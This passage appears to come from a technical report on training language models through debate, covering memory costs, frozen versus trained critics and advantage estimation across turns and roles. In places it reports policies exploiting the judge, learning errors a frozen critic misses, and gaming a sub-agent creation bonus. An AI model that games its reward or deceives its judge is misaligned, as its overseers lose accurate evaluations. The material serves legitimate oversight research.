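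Memory is the easiest requirement to estimate. In a common set-up with 16-bit weights and the Adam optimiser, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Generating text takes only 2 bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 GB to train and another 16 GB for the copy that writes the debates. A frozen critic of the same size adds 16 GB, while a second trained model adds 144 GB. These figures exclude the judge, the working memory for the text, and any copy of the starting model that the trainer keeps to penalise drift.

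| Option | Memory for 8-billion-parameter players | Update streams | What has to stay in step | Software changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, two prompts | 144 GB | One, with turns from both roles | One set of weights in the trainer and the text generator | Role labels, a reward for each role, a stored context for each turn |
| Separate weights, both trained | 288 GB | Two | Two sets of weights, and a record of which versions met | A second trainer, and routing of each turn to the right one |
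| Trained proposer, frozen critic | 160 GB, or 144 GB if the critic runs elsewhere | One | The proposer's weights | A reward function that calls the critic and the judge |
| Recorded debates | 128 GB while training | One | Nothing while training | A script that turns debates into preference data |

Training on recorded debates places the fewest demands on the software. Generation and training happen at different times, so they can use the same machines and neither has to wait for the other. The last row assumes that the team has computed the starting model's probabilities in advance, because preference optimisation compares the policy with that model.

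The drawback of this convenience is that the opponent goes out of date. Arnesen and colleagues refreshed theirs only once during the project, whereas an online system does so after every update. They expect debates between better models to produce more accurate verdicts only "as long as the refutational abilities of models scale alongside their general argumentation skills". In a recorded debate, the critic can answer only the arguments the proposer was making at the time. If the proposer later learns a new misleading argument, the recordings contain no reply to it until the team collects another set.

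### Sharing weights between opponents

The run at Google DeepMind used shared weights, so it needed only one trainer and one optimiser. Kenton and colleagues noted that, with shared weights, the two roles may interfere with each other's learning.

Some simple algebra shows when this happens. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of the proposer's average reward $J$ with respect to the proposer's and the critic's weights, at a moment when the two players have identical weights. The proposer learns to raise $J$ and the critic to lower it, so a plain gradient step on shared weights changes them by $\eta(a-b)$. To first order, the new proposer's gain against the *old* critic is

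$$\eta\,a\cdot(a-b)=\eta\left(\lVert a\rVert^2-a\cdot b\right).$$

With separate weights, the gain would be $\eta\lVert a\rVert^2$. The critic's training cancels part of the proposer's progress if $a\cdot b$ is positive and helps the proposer if it is negative. The product could be negative if learning to find mistakes in other solutions also taught the model to avoid them in its own.

A developer cannot tell which of the two is happening from the reward curve. When both players move, the first-order change in the reward they obtain against each other is

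$$\eta\,(a+b)\cdot(a-b)=\eta\left(\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2\right).$$

The terms in $a\cdot b$ cancel, leaving the same expression that separate weights give. To detect interference, the developer has to test the new proposer against an old critic and the new critic against an old proposer. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so neither formula is exact in practice, but this does not make the reward curve any more informative.

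Outside debate, Zhao and colleagues trained teams with shared weights and teams with a separate model for each role, and concluded that the better choice depends on the task. In one of their workflows, a coder writes a program and a tester writes unit tests for it, and both receive part of their reward for the team's success. In debate the two players' rewards are opposed, which is a further reason to expect interference between their updates if they share weights, although both roles still need much of the same mathematical knowledge.

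The two players can learn separate weights without doubling memory use if they share a frozen main model and each has its own small trainable adapter. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix, an adapter of rank $k$ adds two thin matrices with $2dk$ parameters in total. If $d=4096$ and $k=32$, each adapter adds 262,144 parameters to the matrix's 16.8 million, or about 1.6%. Kenton and colleagues trained all the parameters of their policy, so their results do not show whether two small adapters would be enough.

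Another option is to train the players in alternation. The proposer learns for a while against a fixed critic, then the critic learns against a fixed proposer, and so on. Each phase is an ordinary single-policy run, and only one player at a time needs its gradients and optimiser in memory. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a frozen proposer resembled the second phase, except that its reward relied on correct answers. The length of the phases is hard to choose because long phases let each player adapt too closely to a fixed opponent, which could cause the cycle of learning and forgetting that Irving and colleagues described in 2018, while short phases increase the time needed to load and unload models.

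### A frozen critic as a reward function

If the critic never learns, everything that happens after the solution can go inside the reward function. The trainer passes this function a question $q$ and a solution $y$. The function removes the proposer's private reasoning, requests $K$ critiques from the critic, collects $V$ votes from the judge on each critique, and returns

$$\hat r(q,y)=\frac{1}{KV}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{V}v_{kj},$$

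where $v_{kj}$ is 1 if vote $j$ after critique $k$ favours the proposer and 0 otherwise. This is much slower than comparing an answer with a known one, but the trainer receives a single number in either case. The average value of $\hat r$ for a given solution also stays the same throughout training, because neither the critic nor the judge changes. The usual single-policy loop needs no modification at all.

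The trainer never needs the probabilities of the critic's tokens, so the critic can be a commercial model called over a network. The whole batch also trains the solution, whereas in the two-turn runs by Kenton and colleagues, half of it trained the critic. The function must not count a timed-out call to the critic as a loss for the solution, and the critic stays frozen only if its provider keeps serving the same version.

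A rebuttal complicates this slightly because the policy writes it, so the solution's expected reward depends on how well the current policy can defend it, and that changes during training. A trainer for multi-turn tool use can still handle the exchange.

Other researchers already train models with rewards that depend on a frozen language model. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of methods for adapting agents and their tools, describes a system called s3 that trains a model to search for documents. A second, frozen model reads the documents and answers the question. The search model's reward is the accuracy of those answers minus the frozen model's accuracy when it uses documents from an ordinary search. This reward requires a known answer, while debate uses a judge instead, but data flows through the trainer in the same way.

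Moonshot AI made a similar choice in a much larger system. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator, a model that divides a task into parts and gives them to sub-agents that work in parallel. Only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints from earlier in training, and the trainer treats their outputs as observations from the environment. Moonshot says it does not train them together because of instability and the problem of credit assignment, since the correctness of the final answer does not show how well each sub-agent worked.

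Moonshot could therefore train the orchestrator with the same group-based algorithm as its other reinforcement learning. It also started with small sub-agents to save computation and later moved to larger ones. The underlying model has about a trillion parameters, so training a second copy would have taken many terabytes of memory, although Moonshot does not give memory as a reason.

Zhang calls this the clearest public example of language models trained to coordinate. OpenAI and Anthropic offer products in which several agents work in parallel, but neither has disclosed whether it trains them to coordinate. The evidence about large developers therefore comes mainly from one company.

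Moonshot's choice also concerns partners rather than opponents. An orchestrator loses reward when a sub-agent makes a mistake, so it learns to work around the sub-agents' weaknesses, whereas a proposer gains reward when the critic makes a mistake, so it learns to find and exploit the critic's weaknesses. Moonshot's choice is good evidence that a frozen partner makes training simpler, but no evidence that a frozen critic will keep catching errors.

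Freezing the sub-agents did not remove every opportunity to exploit the reward. To encourage parallel work, Moonshot gave the orchestrator a bonus for creating sub-agents. An orchestrator can get that bonus by creating many sub-agents with no useful work to do, so Moonshot added a second bonus for subtasks that the sub-agents completed. It reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for the final result.

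### Does the critic have to learn?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debates against frozen critics gave results similar to single-player judge training or worse. They concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, but the evidence they present is thin for such a strong claim. They report it in one sentence, which also covers experiments in which the judge could declare a draw, and they give no figures.

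Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, came to a different view in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). They approximated training with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Like training, this makes high-scoring responses more common, but it doesn't change the weights. It also let the researchers strengthen one player without the other.

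For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution, and 20 rebuttals to every critique. The judge had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both words. Suppose that the $N$ solutions are in order of score, from the lowest at $k=1$ to the highest at $k=N$. Drawing $n$ of them with replacement and keeping the best selects solution $k$ with probability

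$$w_k(n)=\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above $k$, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. In a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of selection when $n=1$, 18% when $n=10$ and 33% when $n=20$.

The same calculation in reverse gives the strength of the critic. Let $s(a,c)$ be the judge's score for solution $a$ after critique $c$, and let $c_{(1)},\dots,c_{(M)}$ be the critiques of that solution, from the most damaging to the least. If the critic draws $m$ critiques and uses the most damaging, the solution's expected score is

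$$V_m(a)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\left(\frac{M-j+1}{M}\right)^{m}-\left(\frac{M-j}{M}\right)^{m}\right]s(a,c_{(j)}).$$

The procedure is nested because the critic's selection comes first. The researchers rank the solutions by $V_m$, apply the weights $w_k(n)$ to that ranking, and add up the weights of the correct solutions. The result is the accuracy of a proposer of strength $n$ against a critic of strength $m$. Setting $m=1$ represents a frozen critic that follows its prompt, and $m=10$ represents a critic that has learned to win. Since every setting uses the same pool, the researchers could vary $n$ and $m$ afterwards without generating more text.

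Generating a full set of about 52,500 responses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost roughly US$500 per question, and judging them with a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, added about US$3. The main experiments covered 28 questions in competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, and formal proofs in Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

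When only the judge scored the solutions, selecting programming solutions more strongly raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, which means the proposer was exploiting the judge. On the visual puzzles, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. Adding an unoptimised critic reduced the exploitation on programming and Lean questions. Optimising the critic made almost no further difference to accuracy on programming, Lean or puzzle questions. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on Lean, and optimising the rebuttal added little.

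The extra text alone did not explain the gains on programming and puzzles, where debate also did better than a proposer with a larger reasoning budget. On the Lean questions, the larger budget worked better than debate.

### What the selection experiment can show

Selection depends on the order of the scores, and a stronger critic can change every score without changing the order. In one of the programming examples, an incorrect solution scored 0.59 after a weak critique and 0 after a strong one. If the critic produced each critique half the time, the solution would score about 0.30 on average, and about 0.15 against a best-of-two critic. Suppose a correct solution scored 0.5 or 0.4 after its two critiques. It would score 0.45 on average, and 0.425 against the best-of-two critic. The correct solution ranks first in both cases, so optimising the critic would not improve selection.

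The selection experiment may underestimate the value of a stronger critic in training. The gap between the two solutions grows from about 0.16 to 0.28, and a policy-gradient update depends on the size of that gap as well as on which solution is ahead. A larger gap is also easier to distinguish from the noise in the judge's votes.

The strong critique in that example was also less sound than it appeared. The problem asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The critique uses the case of a walk that starts in the centre, with two endpoints each one step away. The proposer's formula gives 6, and the critique gives the true value as 4. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first endpoint and an average of four more to reach the other. The critique was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation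 was wrong, and the judge accepted it completely. Gould and colleagues present this as a stronger critic successfully computing a counterexample. It shows equally well that optimising a critic selects for whatever persuades the judge, and a critique like this one could just as easily defeat a correct solution.

A follow-up analysis in the comments below the Arcadia Alignment post separates two benefits of generating many critiques. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Choosing the most damaging critique instead added very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. The experiment's "unoptimised" critic was an average over a pool of 50 critiques, so a training run that samples one critique per solution would not get the same benefit.

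More votes from the judge cannot make up for this. If critiques of the same solution differ in their effect with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and individual votes on one critique vary with variance $\sigma_v^2$, the variance of the reward is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{KV}.$$

In their main runs, Kenton and colleagues took eight votes but only one critique per solution, so $V=8$ and $K=1$. The eight votes reduce the second term but not the first. If their frozen-critic experiments used the same settings, the poor result may be partly due to chance variation in which critique the critic wrote.

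The best argument against relying on the selection experiment is that selection is a weaker form of optimization than reinforcement learning. Keeping the best of $n$ responses can multiply the probability of any type of response by at most $n$, since a response of that type has to appear among the $n$ samples. If one solution in a thousand used a certain trick, best-of-20 selection would raise that to 2% at most. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, as the spread of impersonation in the single-player runs at Google DeepMind showed.

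The danger specific to a frozen critic is that, over thousands of questions, a proposer may learn which errors the critic always misses and begin to make them everywhere. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that selection on one question at a time cannot detect this. They also say that their data do not settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Their estimates become noisier as the critic gets stronger, and the proposer may not have been optimised hard enough to make a fixed critic fail. The stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming questions and did harm on at least one.

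### Why the two results may differ

The difference in ability between critic and judge may explain part of the disagreement. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps in debate without training. One condition was that the critic be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the opening argument. They measured this by macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The judge's overall ability did not predict whether debate would help.

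In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, the critic was Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and most of the judges were much weaker. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the untrained policy solved slightly fewer problems than the judge. Solving problems and checking solutions are different skills, but a frozen critic about as good as that policy might not have helped the judge much. If so, the critic would need training to gain the advantage that Sonnet had over most of its judges from the start.

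The critic's instructions may matter as well. Gould and colleagues forbade their critic to concede. In its default prompt, Google DeepMind told the critic to confirm solutions it believed were correct. The critic conceded frequently early in training but rarely by the end, because every concession lowered its reward. If the frozen critics had the same prompt, they would have kept conceding throughout, including in debates where they had missed the error. A mistaken endorsement can make the judge less accurate than if the critic had said nothing. A developer can correct this by rewriting the prompt, without training the critic.

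Training the critic also removed its good concessions. By the end, the critic at Google DeepMind argued against nearly every solution, whichever prompt it had, and often objected that the wording was ambiguous. A frozen critic that concedes when it should would be more useful to the judge, if the proposer does not learn to deceive it.

A small experiment could settle much of this by comparing a frozen critic, a critic replaced with a recent copy of the policy every few hundred updates, and a critic that learns continuously. All three would use the same prompt and the same number of updates to the solution. The first two need only a single-policy trainer. If the frozen critic works at first and then fails while the replaced one keeps working, the critic has to keep up with the proposer but does not need its own update stream. If both fail and the trained critic succeeds, Kenton and colleagues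 are right and the extra software is unavoidable. Until someone runs this experiment, a frozen critic is a reasonable first attempt but a poor basis for a long run on questions without known answers, because nobody would notice if accuracy fell.

### What the training software supports

Most open-source training software was not designed for two learners. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that four widely used packages, TRL, verl, AReaL and OpenRLHF, mainly support a single agent: one pattern of interaction with the environment, one policy with one store of data, and one pool of hardware. Jiang, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMARL*, say the same of verl, AReaL and OpenRLHF. Both groups were introducing a replacement and had reason to stress these limits. The packages also change quickly, so these descriptions may not fit later versions.

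A package that trains one policy can train both sides of a debate if they share weights. The trainer receives one model and a batch of turns, each with its own context and advantage. SPIRAL does this for its zero-sum games, and so did the run at Google DeepMind. The developer has to write the code that runs the debate and gives each turn the right reward, but doesn't need a second optimiser for either task.

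Separate weights require new infrastructure. The system by Zhao and colleagues gives each model its own pool of GPUs, with one process that generates text and another that updates the weights. CPUs run the environments, and a router sends each finished turn to the update process for the weights that produced it. In a debate, the solution and the rebuttal would go to the proposer's pool and the critique to the critic's. Each policy then learns only from text that its current version wrote.

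Zhao and colleagues tested this system with models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs. By the estimate above, two trained 8-billion-parameter players take 288 GB of the machine's 640 GB of GPU memory. Two 30-billion-parameter players would take about 1,080 GB and would not fit. On planning tasks, trained teams solved 96.0% to 99.5% of problems, compared with 14.0% to 47.0% for a single agent also trained with reinforcement learning. This comparison changes the number of agents as well as the training method, so it does not measure the value of separate weights.

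Debate would also need a different reward. Each agent in that system receives a weighted share of the team's reward plus a reward of its own. Setting the team's weight to zero and the individual rewards to $r$ and $1-r$ would make two agents opponents. But the system scores each response as soon as an agent has written it, while in a debate the judge can't score a solution until it has read the replies. The software would therefore have to finish the debate before computing any advantage.

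Jiang and colleagues, who work mainly at JD.com and Huawei, address the problem of scale. They report that MARTI, a system for training several agents, ran on only three machines, with models of no more than 3 billion parameters. They also measured their own workload, a group of agents that assists online merchants. A few central agents handled more than 76% of the requests while the others often sat idle, and the slowest interactions took nearly 170 seconds. When every agent had a fixed share of the hardware, average utilisation during weight updates was only 18.8%, because many agents had no data to train on at a given moment.

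FlexMARL stores every exchange as a graph that records which earlier responses each response depends on and which version of the policy produced it. The system starts computing an agent's gradients as soon as some of that agent's data is ready, but it waits for the full batch before updating the weights, so that all the data in a batch comes from one version. When an agent has nothing to learn, the system frees its GPUs and moves its weights and optimiser data to ordinary memory until the agent needs them again. Jiang and colleagues report that training ran up to 7.3 times faster than with existing systems and that hardware utilisation was up to 5.6 times as high.

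A two-player debate would probably gain less, because its turn order is fixed and both players produce training data in every batch, so there is less imbalance to correct. Moving an inactive player out of GPU memory would still be valuable, because the main objection to separate weights is that they double the memory requirement. While the proposer's weights are changing, the critic's optimiser data can be kept in cheaper memory, which reduces the extra GPU memory needed but adds transfer time.

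## Assigning credit across turns and players

Two players write a debate, but it ends with one verdict. If the judge rejects a solution, the solution may have been wrong, the critique may have been misleading, or the proposer may have defended a correct solution badly. The trainer has to compute an advantage for every turn from the vote share alone. This problem arises whether or not the players share weights. Freezing the critic does not remove it if the debate includes a rebuttal, because the proposer then writes two turns for one reward.

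### The same reward for every turn

The simplest method gives each turn the final reward of the player who wrote it. Let $T_P$ be the set of turns the proposer writes, and let $c_t$ be everything the proposer has read before turn $t$. The gradient for the proposer's weights is then

$$\nabla_{\theta_P}J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\in T_P}(r-b)\,\nabla_{\theta_P}\log\pi_{\theta_P}(y_t\mid c_t)\Big],$$

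where $r$ is the proposer's vote share and $b$ is the reference value. The critic's words affect $r$, but they add no term of their own, because their probabilities do not depend on the proposer's weights. If the players share weights, the critic's turns add a second sum of the same form with $1-r$ in place of $r$.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. A single update may well reward a poor rebuttal because the solution before it was strong. Over many debates, though, poor rebuttals win less often than good ones in the same position, and the average update reflects that difference.

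The drawback is noise. Write $Q(c_t,y_t)$ for the average reward that follows turn $y_t$, taken over everything the players and the judge might write afterwards. The variance of the reward at that point in the debate splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r\mid c_t)=\operatorname{Var}\big(Q(c_t,y_t)\mid c_t\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid c_t,y_t)\mid c_t\big].$$

The variance of $Q$ comes from differences between the responses the player could have written. The remaining variance comes from chance, including which reply the opponent samples.

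Suppose a solution contains an error that the critic finds half the time. The solution earns 0.25 when the critic finds the error and 0.75 otherwise, so it earns 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.25. A sound solution to the same problem earns 0.7. The flawed solution scores higher in half of all debates, even though its average is 0.2 lower. The trainer would need to average about six critiques of the flawed solution to reduce the standard error to 0.1, half the difference between the two solutions.

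This kind of luck makes the solution's reward the least reliable, because the rest of the debate comes after the solution. In a two-turn debate, only the judge's votes come after the critique. The solution is also the turn that developers most want to improve.

### Four debates on one question

A reference value cannot remove the randomness in what happens after a turn, but a bad one adds more noise. Suppose the policy plays four debates on one question and the proposer's vote shares are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The trainer could subtract the mean of all eight rewards, or it could subtract separate means for the proposer and the critic.

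| Debate | Proposer's reward | Advantage, pooled mean | Advantage, role mean | Critic's reward | Advantage, pooled mean | Advantage, role mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.125 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.375 |
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.375 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.375 |
| Mean | 0.625 | +0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0 |

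The pooled mean is 0.5 however well each player does, because the two rewards in each debate add up to one. The proposer won more than half of the votes here, so its advantages average +0.125, and the update tends to make its solutions more likely and the critiques less likely. The second solution did worse than the average solution, but its advantage is zero instead of the −0.125 it would get with role means.

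Pooling does not bias the update. The number 0.5 does not depend on anything the players write, so it is a legitimate reference value. If $\mu_P$ is the proposer's true average reward on the question and $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of solution $i$, then

$$\left(r_i-\tfrac12\right)g_i=(r_i-\mu_P)\,g_i+\left(\mu_P-\tfrac12\right)g_i.$$

The last term is a constant times $g_i$, so it averages to zero. It raises the probability of the four sampled solutions, but a different sample would have raised others, and these effects cancel over many samples.

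Using the pooled mean still makes each update noisier. If the length of $g_i$ is unrelated to the reward, the average squared size of a term in the update is proportional to $\sigma_P^2+(\mu_P-\tfrac12)^2$ with the pooled mean and to $\sigma_P^2$ with the role mean, where $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance of the proposer's rewards. In the example, $\sigma_P^2$ is about 0.078 and pooling adds 0.016, or 20%. The increase grows quickly as the game becomes one-sided. If the judge always voted unanimously and the proposer won 90% of its debates, pooling would raise the figure from 0.09 to 0.25. If both players won half the time, pooling would add nothing.

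Omitting the reference value would be even worse, because with raw vote shares the figure in the example is $\sigma_P^2+\mu_P^2\approx 0.47$, six times the value with role means.

### An average for each role

In the Qwen run, the trainer grouped rewards by question and role, keeping the proposer's separate from the critic's. Each update used 64 questions with eight debates on each, which gave 128 groups of eight rewards. The trainer subtracted each group's mean from the rewards in that group. This seemed to help in the team's small tests, but the team published no figures. It requires a small change to the software, which must label each group by question and role instead of by question alone.

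Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used a running average instead of a group. They trained one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker) and a negotiation game. Even with identical weights, the two sides of a game can have different prospects, because one moves first or knows less. The method, called role-conditioned advantage estimation, keeps a reference value $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and role $p$ and updates it after every game:

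$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow\alpha\,b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

Here $R_p$ is the final reward, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average changes. Every turn the player took in that game receives the same advantage. Since the update comes first, $b_{G,p}$ already includes the current reward. Substituting one formula into the other gives $A_{G,p}=\alpha(R_p-b_{\text{old}})$. The old average depends only on earlier games, so it satisfies the rule that a reference value must not depend on the response, and the factor $\alpha$ changes only the size of the step.

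The most striking evidence for treating the roles separately comes from a comparison run in the same paper, in which Liu and colleagues gave each turn the raw reward. This is equivalent to using a pooled mean, because the rewards in a zero-sum game always average zero. The model's reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it produced little more than "bet", and its score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With role-conditioned averages, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. The paper puts the collapse within 100 updates in one passage and after 200 in another.

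Liu and colleagues attribute the policy's drift towards degenerate answers to the high variance of the gradient. This noise cancels on average, so one possible explanation for the permanent damage is that a policy can't easily undo some kinds of drift. Once a model has drifted towards answering without reasoning, it samples few long responses, so training rarely reinforces them even though they win more often.

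A running average suits these games better than it would suit debate. Every game of tic-tac-toe starts from the same empty board, whereas debates start from questions of very different difficulty. If the proposer earns 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones, and both are equally common, its running average will be about 0.6. Solutions to easy questions will then have an average advantage of +0.3, and solutions to hard questions −0.3, whatever their quality. Comparing rewards only within the same question and role avoids this, but requires several debates on each question.

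### Rewards for individual turns

A role mean still gives the solution and the rebuttal the same advantage. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, tried to separate a player's turns from one another. They also trained a small Qwen model on games, including a cooperative card game called Hanabi, and they also grouped rewards by role. If $r_k$ is the reward a player receives at its turn $k$, their estimator first adds up everything from that turn onwards and then subtracts the mean of these sums for the role:

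$$R_k=\sum_{j=k}^{K}r_j,\qquad A_k=R_k-\operatorname{mean}(R^{p}),$$

where $K$ is the player's last turn and $R^{p}$ contains the sums for every turn by players in role $p$.

The advantages depend on whether the mean is subtracted before or after the rewards from later turns are added. The original GRPO method for stepwise rewards subtracts the mean first. Suppose the proposer in the four debates now also gives a rebuttal, which receives the vote share $r$, while the solution earns nothing by itself. The eight rewards are then four zeros and the values 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 1, with a mean of 0.3125. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the solution gets a sensible advantage of $r-2\times 0.3125=r-0.625$, but the rebuttal gets $r-0.3125$. The average rebuttal would have an advantage of about +0.31 merely because it came last. Adding first gives $r-0.625$ for both turns.

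When the verdict is the only reward, however, $R_k$ equals $r$ at every turn, so the estimator gives the same result as ordinary role groups. It can distinguish between turns only if some of them have their own rewards. Yuan and colleagues used a small bonus for each correctly formatted move, a large penalty for an invalid one, and an adjustment for length. A debate could use similar penalties. A formatting error in the solution would then lower only the solution's return, while an overlong rebuttal would lower the return of both turns. This is reasonable because a solution can provoke a long rebuttal, but a rebuttal cannot cause an error in the solution before it.

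Yuan and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested the resulting models on the games used in training. In the competitive games, the models played against strong search-based or equilibrium opponents. The scores are normalised returns, and the number before the slash is for the player who moves first.

| Game | Full method | No turn-level estimator | No role groups |
|---|---|---|---|
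| Tic-tac-toe | 75.30 / 32.10 | 74.60 / 24.15 | 82.70 / 31.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 79.04 / 22.49 | 92.49 / 21.02 | 75.37 / 19.55 |
| Mini Hanabi | 55.55 | 53.20 | 52.50 |

The results only partly support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the turn-level estimator and role groups are both essential. When moving first, the poker model scored 13 points higher without the turn-level estimator, and the tic-tac-toe model scored 7 points higher without role groups.

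Results on unfamiliar games support the method more strongly, but they are also inconsistent. The poker model scored 63.94 and 62.10 in the two positions of a larger poker game. Without the turn-level estimator, it scored 32.26 and 31.23, and without role groups, it scored 35.73 and 21.50. But the tic-tac-toe model improved in the second position of that game when either component was removed.

The researchers also argue that role groups matter only if the players' returns have different distributions, which agrees with the $(\mu_P-\tfrac12)^2$ term above. Their scores fit this argument less well, since removing role groups lowered scores by about three points in Hanabi, where the two players have similar returns, and by about the same amount in Kuhn poker, where they do not. For debate, the algebra is a better guide than these ablations, and it implies that role means are a low-overhead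 safeguard against a one-sided game.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Many trainers also divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of this on teams of cooperating agents. All the agents in a team receive the same reward, but their average rewards per turn can differ, because the team may call some agents more often when a task is going badly. Suppose a search agent takes one turn in a successful episode with reward 1 and three turns in a failed episode with reward 0. The average over episodes is 0.5, but the average over the search agent's turns is 0.25.

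If the trainer uses one mean $\mu$ and one standard deviation $\sigma$ for the whole team, Feng and colleagues show that the average squared gradient for agent $k$ contains the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over that agent's own turns. A further term depends on how rewards and gradients vary together, and they find that it is usually much smaller. An agent whose rewards lie far from the team's average therefore gets very large gradients, which can destabilise training. Their remedy is to use each agent's own statistics, $A=(R-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$, which makes the factor equal to 1.

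Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised average accuracy over 16 attempts by 5.6% on mathematics and by 15.2% on a search task with several turns. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose by 4.6% and 13.1%, respectively. It also largely eliminated the sudden jumps in gradient size.

Debate has less to gain from this remedy than the results suggest, because these jumps cannot arise in the same way. In a two-turn debate, one reward is always one minus the other, so the players' rewards have equal variance and their means lie equally far from 0.5. The pooled variance is

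$$\sigma^2=\sigma_P^2+\left(\mu_P-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

which is identical to the numerator of the factor, so the factor is already 1 for both players. Pooling does not enlarge the gradient, but it replaces part of the signal with noise. In the four debates above, that part is one sixth. If the proposer writes two of three turns, the factor can rise above 1 for the critic, but it never exceeds 2. These limits apply to the vote shares only. A heavy format penalty that affects one role more than the other could still produce the large gradients that Feng and colleagues describe.

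Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences when rewards are vote shares. If the proposer wins every vote but one across four debates with eight votes each, its rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.875. After division, the solution that lost one vote has an advantage of about −1.73, the same as if it had lost all eight. Subtracting the role mean without dividing avoids this.

### Comparing responses in the same context

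The mean reward for a role does not account for which solution each critique had to attack. In the third debate, the critic earned 0.75 and received an advantage of +0.375, the largest in its group. If the trainer had instead kept the third solution and sampled four critiques of it, with rewards of 0.75, 1, 0.875 and 0.875, the mean would be 0.875. The original critique would then have an advantage of −0.125, because it was slightly worse than the average critique of that very weak solution.

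The critic has no influence over the solution it receives, so such errors cancel over many debates, but they can easily be larger than the real differences between critiques. A separate network could predict the verdict from the debate so far, giving a reference value for each context as in PPO, but it would take up memory and need continual training as the players improve. Comparing several responses to the same text is simpler.

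Ordinary sampling does not produce comparisons between critiques of the same solution, because each separate debate has a different solution. Zhao and colleagues point out that grouping responses by agent and turn then leaves only one response in each group after the first turn. A response compared only with itself always has an advantage of zero.

One method samples several candidate responses at every turn, four in the reported experiments, and computes advantages among them. The system then continues the episode from the candidate with the highest reward and discards the rest, so the number of responses grows in proportion to the number of turns.

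Debate lacks the immediate score that this selection needs. Even if the trainer completed a debate for every candidate to get one, always continuing from the best candidate would change what the players practise on. The critic would mostly see the highest-scoring of four solutions, and the proposer would mostly answer the most damaging of four critiques. That may be useful practice, but the trainer is trying to improve average reward in the game without this selection.

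Arnesen and colleagues instead branch each debate and keep every branch. They choose one player as the target. The target writes two opening speeches and its opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the first turn. For each version, the target writes two speeches for the second turn and the opponent writes one. The judge scores the four resulting transcripts.

Suppose the judge's confidence in the target is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two transcripts that contain the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that contain the second. Each opening's score is the average over its two transcripts, which is 0.7 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Each reply gets the score of its own transcript. This gives three preference pairs: 0.7 against 0.4 for the openings, 0.8 against 0.6 for the replies to the first opening, and 0.5 against 0.3 for the replies to the second.

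The replies in a pair face the same speeches by the opponent, so their scores differ only because of the target's words and any noise in the judgement. The comparison between openings is less reliable, because each opening's average covers two follow-ups by the target but only a single second speech by the opponent. If the opponent happens to answer one opening unusually well, that affects both transcripts that share the opening.

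If the target makes $m$ speeches, the tree has $2^m$ transcripts and $2^m-1$ pairs. Five speeches give 32 transcripts and 31 pairs, so the computation per pair hardly changes, but the pairs are badly distributed, with sixteen for the final speech and only one for the opening. If both players branched $G$ ways at each of $n$ turns, the judge would have to read $G^n$ transcripts for every question, or 512 with eight branches and three turns.

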